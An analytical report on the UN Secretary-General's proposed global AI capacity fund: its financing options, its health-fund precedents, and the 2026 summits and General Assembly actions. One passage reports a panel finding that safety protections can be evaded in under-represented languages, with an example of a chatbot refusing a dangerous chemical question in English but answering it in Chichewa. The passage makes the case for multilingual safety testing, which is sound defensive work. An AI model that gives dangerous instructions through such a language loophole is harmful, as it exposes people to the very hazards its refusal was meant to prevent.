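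**Debt swaps** would not need to bring cash into the fund. A creditor would cancel part of a country's debt, and the country would invest an equivalent amount in AI. Guterres presented this as immediate relief for the country's budget. But a finance ministry that must spend the full cancelled amount on AI has no more money for anything else, although the money stays in the country. A swap is worse for a government that was not going to repay in full, because it has to find new money for the AI spending.

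Guterres also listed grants that reduce the risk of investing in local AI companies, and schemes that bundle local bank loans to AI projects and resell them. He expected these to work only once a country had its minimum capacity, so they could not help pay for that capacity.

### Do the health precedents carry over?

For the transaction scheme, Guterres cited Unitaid, a global health agency that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. That is roughly $130 million a year over about 19 years. At the same pace, the AI fund would need more than seven years to collect $1 billion and about 23 years to collect $3 billion.

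The comparison also makes the plan look better than it is, because the ticket charge is a tax. Passengers must pay it wherever a government has imposed it, and an airline cannot drop out after a bad year. That compulsion made Unitaid's income dependable. Guterres borrowed the idea of taking a tiny amount from a very large number of payments, but he acknowledged that his version would depend on donations.

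Guterres modeled the fund's spending on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002 and ties its payments to results. AI capacity has no measure as good as the number of people a clinic treats. A country could meet a milestone for publishing a strategy by having a consultant write one in a month, and a computing cluster that passes inspection may sit idle afterward. Guterres proposed copying the health fund's national coordinating committees and technical review panels, among other features, but not its independent inspector general, although he did want independent evaluations.

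The model for the bonds was Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Donors make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turns them into bonds, and Gavi gets the proceeds immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the scheme's first five years. Early spending suits vaccines because a child vaccinated this year is protected for many years. But processors age quickly, so donors could still be paying in year 15 for machines that a centre scrapped in year six. Guterres suggested using the bonds for data centres, which makes more sense for the buildings and power supply than for the processors.

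All three health funds are still running, while the AI fund might close within a few years. Yet Guterres wrote that skills need constant updating and therefore continuing investment. He expected countries that reached tier 1 to qualify more easily for development finance. But he wrote that private funding is extremely hard to get at tier 1, so a country that had just lost the fund's support would depend heavily on the development banks.

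### Why companies would give

Guterres called capacity-building "an investment in shared prosperity". To persuade companies to contribute, he argued that the contribution would be so small that customers and shareholders would barely notice it, and that countries that gained AI tools would become new markets.

However, a company can sell to those new markets whether or not it helped create them. A consortium would reduce this problem if all the main rivals joined, since none would then be paying for the others. But members could leave whenever profits fell.

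In-kind deals give companies a stronger motive, because the donor itself gains the customers, but they also create a greater risk of dependence. A university that builds its systems on one company's free cloud credits may have to become a paying customer when the credits run out. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN's wider plans for spreading AI may strengthen the dependence on large Northern firms that the UN warns about, because the plans rely on private companies for infrastructure, compute and expertise.

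The 2025 plan offers some protection against this. Countries would receive help only at their own request and in line with their national strategies, open-source models would give them an alternative to proprietary ones, and companies would not have undue weight in the fund's advisory group. Relying on national strategies is the weak point, because most of the countries the fund is meant to help do not have one.

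The UN also has a conflict of interest to manage. Its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which leads the work on financing options, had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* therefore calls for clear and consistent rules on vetting outside money.

### Another fund among many

Guterres warned that the spread of AI initiatives could lead to duplicated administration, competition between funds and pilots that nobody expands, citing the fragmentation of green and climate funds. A new AI fund could make these problems worse. He replied that the fund would complement existing UN funds and serve countries that others overlook, while the coordination platform would help everybody avoid overlap. Both would be new structures in a field he already considered crowded.

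Governments could instead enlarge an existing body such as the UN's Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund, which already has a section for digital projects. The Advisory Body had found that existing UN funds struggled to raise private money, had little AI expertise and did not always pay organisations outside the UN. Governments could correct at least the last two of these weaknesses by hiring specialists and changing the rules. A new fund would not raise private money more easily just because it was new. The best argument for a separate fund is probably that donors like to give to a visible cause.

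### What remains of the commons

Guterres kept parts of the Advisory Body's commons, mostly outside the fund. The in-kind contributions include shared data sets and access to distributed computing. He encouraged countries to adapt open-source models to save money, and he invited governments to offer AI centres for a UN-supported network. But the proposed global repository would collect examples of AI in use, whereas the Advisory Body's would have held models and data sets. The fund's design does not include shared testing tools.

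The fund itself would pay for national centres, national data and national strategies. There is a good case for this, since a country needs trained people before it can use a commons, and its government may not want hospitals to depend on a cluster that a neighbour controls. But Malawi and Zambia could each receive a grant and record similar farming advice in closely related languages without sharing the results, because the plan does not require recipients to publish what they make. Each grant could require an open licence for data, models and test questions, with exceptions for private or sensitive material. This would cost little and restore much of the original idea.

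Other proposals have focused more on sharing. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) included a framework that would link regional centres, shared compute and multilingual data sets to a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. At a summit in Barbados that November, participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

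### What the General Assembly did with the plan

The UN page that tracks this part of the Compact marks the milestone as "Completed" because the task was to submit a report. The public record does not show that the Assembly has adopted or rejected any of the report's options.

On 26 August 2025, eight weeks after the report's date, member states set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue. Their resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), does not mention the fund. It refers to using existing UN and other mechanisms to address capacity gaps.

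Developing countries tried again in December, during a review of the UN's older agreements on the information society. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that the G77 sought stronger commitments on AI capacity-building and technology transfer, while the European Union and others wanted to stay in line with the Compact. The resulting *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* again relies on existing mechanisms for AI. It also invites the International Telecommunication Union to form a task force on paying for digital development in general. The task force will report in 2027.

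At India's summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, the top of his earlier range, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The UN still had trouble finding much smaller sums that November, when an Assembly committee approved a text on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next global dialogue, a meeting of at most two days.

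## India's 2026 summit and the campaign for the fund up to December 2026

Guterres named his $3 billion target at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. The summit was the first in its series to be held in the Global South, after earlier ones in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. India made wider access to AI resources one of the summit's seven themes. Ninety countries have since endorsed the summit's declaration, which does not include the fund or commit any money.

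### What the governments endorsed

The version of the declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as supporters. Support grew after the summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations when the text came out late on Saturday, a day later than most people expected. An early list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names and omits Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala.

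India did well to get the United States, the United Kingdom and China to endorse the summit's declaration, since the first two had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. Chile and all 27 members of the European Union also endorsed it, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did. Kenya and Morocco were among the 12, but Nigeria was not.

India attracted so many governments partly because endorsement commits them to very little. In most cases they "take note of" the summit's initiatives, a phrase that in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The initiatives are voluntary and have no budgets or deadlines.

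| Initiative | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | A framework for promoting access to basic AI resources and supporting local innovation |
| Global AI Impact Commons | A platform for copying and expanding successful uses of AI in other regions |
| Trusted AI Commons | Technical resources, tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can access and adapt |
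| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | A way for participating institutions to pool their AI research capabilities |
| Platform on social empowerment | An exchange of knowledge about widening the use of AI |
| Guidance on skills | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Guidance on infrastructure | Principles and a playbook on resilient, energy-efficient AI |

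The charter's purpose is closest to the fund's. A country without processors could cite it when asking for help, but nobody would be obliged to respond.

Of the two initiatives called "commons", the Trusted AI Commons fits the name better, provided contributors release their tools and benchmarks under open terms. It could supply some of the shared testing tools that Guterres left out of the fund's design in 2025. The Global AI Impact Commons mainly spreads examples of how AI is used. A health ministry in Senegal might learn from it how a hospital elsewhere uses AI to read chest X-rays, but the ministry would still need the model, suitable data and people to run it.

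Governments agreed that open-source applications "and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" could help AI spread. That wording covers cheap proprietary apps as well as models that anyone can alter. Governments also supported training for workers and public officials, and said that using AI requires good digital infrastructure and affordable connections. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported a separate commitment on data sets and tests for under-represented languages.

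### India's model at home

India's domestic programme is a more useful example for other countries than the declaration. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 103.7 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. Private cloud companies offer processors through a government scheme, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for eligible researchers, start-ups and public bodies. The government does not have to own every machine, and users have a reason not to waste processor time because they pay the rest of the bill.

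Language data come from Bhashini, the government programme that worked with Current AI on an offline device. Bhashini gathers speech and text, partly from volunteers, in India's 22 constitutionally recognised languages and supports translation and speech tools built on these data. A separate public platform, AIKosh, offers data sets and models.

Together these programmes look much like the Advisory Body's list of what a global fund should pay for. But India has a large tax base, a domestic cloud industry and one government to decide who gets the subsidy. Its five-year budget for one country exceeds $1 billion, the low end of Guterres's range for the whole fund. Several small countries sharing a cluster would have to agree on who pays, who uses it first and whose law protects the data.

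The language data would be easier to share across borders than processor time subsidised by Indian taxpayers. The 22 languages include Bengali, Nepali, Tamil and Urdu, which each have many speakers in neighbouring countries. A developer in Dhaka could use Bengali recordings from India if the licence allowed it.

### The $3 billion appeal

Guterres wanted the fund to build basic capacity in developing countries, including skills, data and affordable computing power, according to United Nations in India (2026). He said $3 billion was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies that take in more than $300 billion a year.

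Fortune put the investment boost from the New Delhi summit at $200 billion, but described the week as "thinner on binding commitments". Investors expect to earn that money back, but the fund is meant for countries where they probably could not.

The declaration did not take up Guterres's appeal. A draft of 10 February, available in the Council of the EU's document register, already contained the passage on access to AI resources nine days before he spoke. The timing only partly explains the omission, because his financing report had been public for seven months and any government that wanted the fund in the text had time to propose it.

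The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, credited India in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) with drawing attention to the need to democratise AI resources. Two months later, it asked for something more specific.

### The capacity network goes ahead without the fund

The Advisory Body had designed its network of AI centres and its fund to work together, but governments have moved faster on the network. Saudi Arabia and Kenya promoted it early on with a joint call at the General Assembly. By the New Delhi summit, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Six were African: Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. The others were Brazil, China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Vietnam.

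The UN launched the network on 5 July 2026 with 19 countries and organisations. Twelve days later, Guterres said more than 20 countries had nominated centres, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported.

Nominating a centre costs a government little, because it can choose an institute it already pays for. The centres can exchange courses, advice and perhaps data straight away. But without the fund, a centre in Guinea that needs a computing cluster has no common budget to draw on.

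### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened the day after the network's launch. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. If so, the dialogue did much to correct the exclusion that the Advisory Body had measured in 2024.

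Developing countries came seeking funding. The UN had received more than 1,500 written submissions since January. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (2026) reported that governments ranked capacity-building first, while most companies, academics and civil society groups ranked safety first.

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asked governments to establish the fund as part of widening access to finance for AI infrastructure. It argued that countries without their own capabilities will come to depend on foreign systems, including some that companies have trained on those countries' own data. It called for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" in place of declarations of intent.

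Two of the South Centre's other requests are in tension. It supported open-source AI, which would let countries adapt systems and avoid depending on one supplier, but it also wanted governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource and control how others mine it. A government could use that control to protect patients' records, but also to stop a neighbour from using harmless recordings of farming advice. An AI commons needs some agreement on which data countries will share, and a fund could make that agreement a condition of its grants.

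Civil society groups were more concerned with who owns the computing infrastructure. Third World Network reported that two coalitions called for "a global facility for public compute", a central hub that would coordinate research centres that researchers from developing countries could use. The coalitions pointed out that even open-source models often run on infrastructure that a few corporations control. This is a fair objection to relying on free models alone, although the facility would need a large and permanent budget.

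The dialogue's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. The abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls sustained investment "essential" and stresses capacity over access alone, but does not mention the fund. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reported calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. Almost any government could accept that language because it does not specify who would invest or through which body.

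### Who supports the fund, and who objects to what

Votes on AI governance are a poor guide to governments' views on the fund, because a government can reject a UN role in governing AI and still pay for computers in Malawi, or support that role and pay nothing. Zambia, for example, abstained in November over resources.

The **United States** rejects global governance of AI, and in 2024 it asked the UN to rely on existing institutions and development banks. This objection does not by itself rule out a contribution, because a voluntary fund would have no authority over American companies. But the United States is an unlikely donor, because its money would enlarge the UN's role in AI, which it wants to keep small. It nonetheless endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and organisers expected a senior American diplomat at the November summit in Barbados.

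The **European Union** is much friendlier to the UN's role. In *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), its diplomatic service, the EEAS, called the Geneva dialogue a milestone. The EU's known reservations about new bodies date from the Compact negotiations. Guterres's 2025 report addressed some of them, but the EU has not publicly offered money in response.

China has backed the UN network while building its own institution. Its World AI Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Beijing can probably choose projects and partners more freely there than through a fund with a steering committee of donors and recipients. Developing countries can join both, but the UN fund would have to raise elsewhere any money that China puts through its own organisation.

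The G77's repeated calls for the fund are the clearest statement of support from developing countries. Individual governments have said less in public. These countries give mostly the same reasons as the South Centre, which are too little infrastructure, too few skilled people and a fear of dependence. African governments have been the most active on the network. Brazil and Trinidad and Tobago nominated institutions for it in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Kazakhstan, Vietnam and India did so in Asia.

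Some of the bloc's members stand to gain more from the fund than others. Brazil and India already have computing centres and AI companies, and would hardly count as "AI nascent" in Guterres's tiers. Both are also invited to AI talks outside the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how France involved Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in the G7's AI discussions in 2026. Small island states and landlocked countries have fewer such openings and more reason to want a fund at the UN.

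### Another source of finance for Africa

African governments may get money sooner from the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched in Nairobi in February 2026, than from the proposed fund. A UNDP delegation visited the bank's headquarters in Abidjan in October to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). Work will start in five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026).

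The number in the name is a goal. Unlike charities, development banks usually count loans and the private investment their own money attracts as finance they have mobilised.

The bank has the staff and experience to appraise a data centre, and it can start without the General Assembly's permission. It projects that inclusive adoption of AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's economy, which supports its case for lending. But a loan suits a data centre with paying customers better than a set of Chichewa test questions that anyone may use for free. The initiative also does not help vulnerable states outside Africa. It could reduce some of the demand on a UN fund, which could then concentrate on grants for the poorest countries and on shared data.

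### Why access is not enough

In November, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its second thematic brief, on capacity-building, which provided better evidence on what such grants should buy. The General Assembly had approved the panel's 40 members in February by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026).

The panel found that countries do not need to build frontier models, the most advanced general systems. They can use existing systems, adapt open ones or build small models for particular tasks. Such small models have already brought documented benefits in health and farming, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. But access to AI does not ensure that a country benefits, because people also need relevant data, expertise and institutions that can judge whether a system works.

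Language is the panel's clearest example. Models perform substantially worse in many under-represented languages, and users can get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. A chatbot might refuse in English to explain how to make a dangerous mixture of farm chemicals but explain it in Chichewa, and an official who tested it only in English would approve the chatbot.

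The panel's remedy is to build test sets with native speakers, who could write questions as farmers or patients would ask them, have local experts judge the answers, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model. These tests cost little compared with a computing cluster, and countries with a common language can share them. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reported that the panel wants such testing, including in dialects, before governments use models in public services.

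Boechat also said that about two billion people, 24 per cent of the world's population, were still offline in 2026, and that 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June, compared with 16.2 per cent in the Global South. The gap in benefit may be larger than the gap in use if the systems work badly in people's own languages.

On spending, the panel favours the shared parts of the original proposal. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported the panel's judgement that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. The panel also found that developers can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. These findings support Tisné's view that data is the main bottleneck, and they weaken the case for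 giving every country its own cluster. They also make the lack of a publication requirement in Guterres's plan look more serious, since others can make little use of data that a grantee keeps private.

### The fund in December 2026

On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund and asked governments to support it. By early December there was no public sign of the recommendations or of a pledge from any government, company or foundation. Donors sometimes negotiate in private, so some may have made offers, but Guterres announced none at the AI safety summit he and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November, which would have been an obvious occasion. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica, still describes the fund as something he "has proposed".

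In New Delhi he had presented the fund as a way to spread AI and its benefits, but in Bridgetown he presented it as a way to narrow the gap in countries' ability to manage AI's risks. Before the Bridgetown summit, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

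This gives donors a more selfish reason to pay, because an attack that begins on a poorly defended network abroad can reach a rich country's banks and hospitals. If Guterres or his successor wants to raise money on that basis, the fund will need to pay for incident teams and shared safety tests, which the 2025 design barely covers, if at all.

The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome in Bridgetown. The summit's call to action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reported, but it does not record any funding.

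When Guterres leaves office at the end of December after ten years, the fund will lose its most prominent advocate. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) called the handover a critical moment for AI governance. The next Secretary-General could publish the promised recommendations, shrink the fund or put the effort into the network instead.

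Governments will meet for the second Global Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Supporters can bring up the fund there, but the first dialogue ended in a co-chairs' summary. A UN fund of the kind Guterres proposed would still need the General Assembly's backing and a first contributor.
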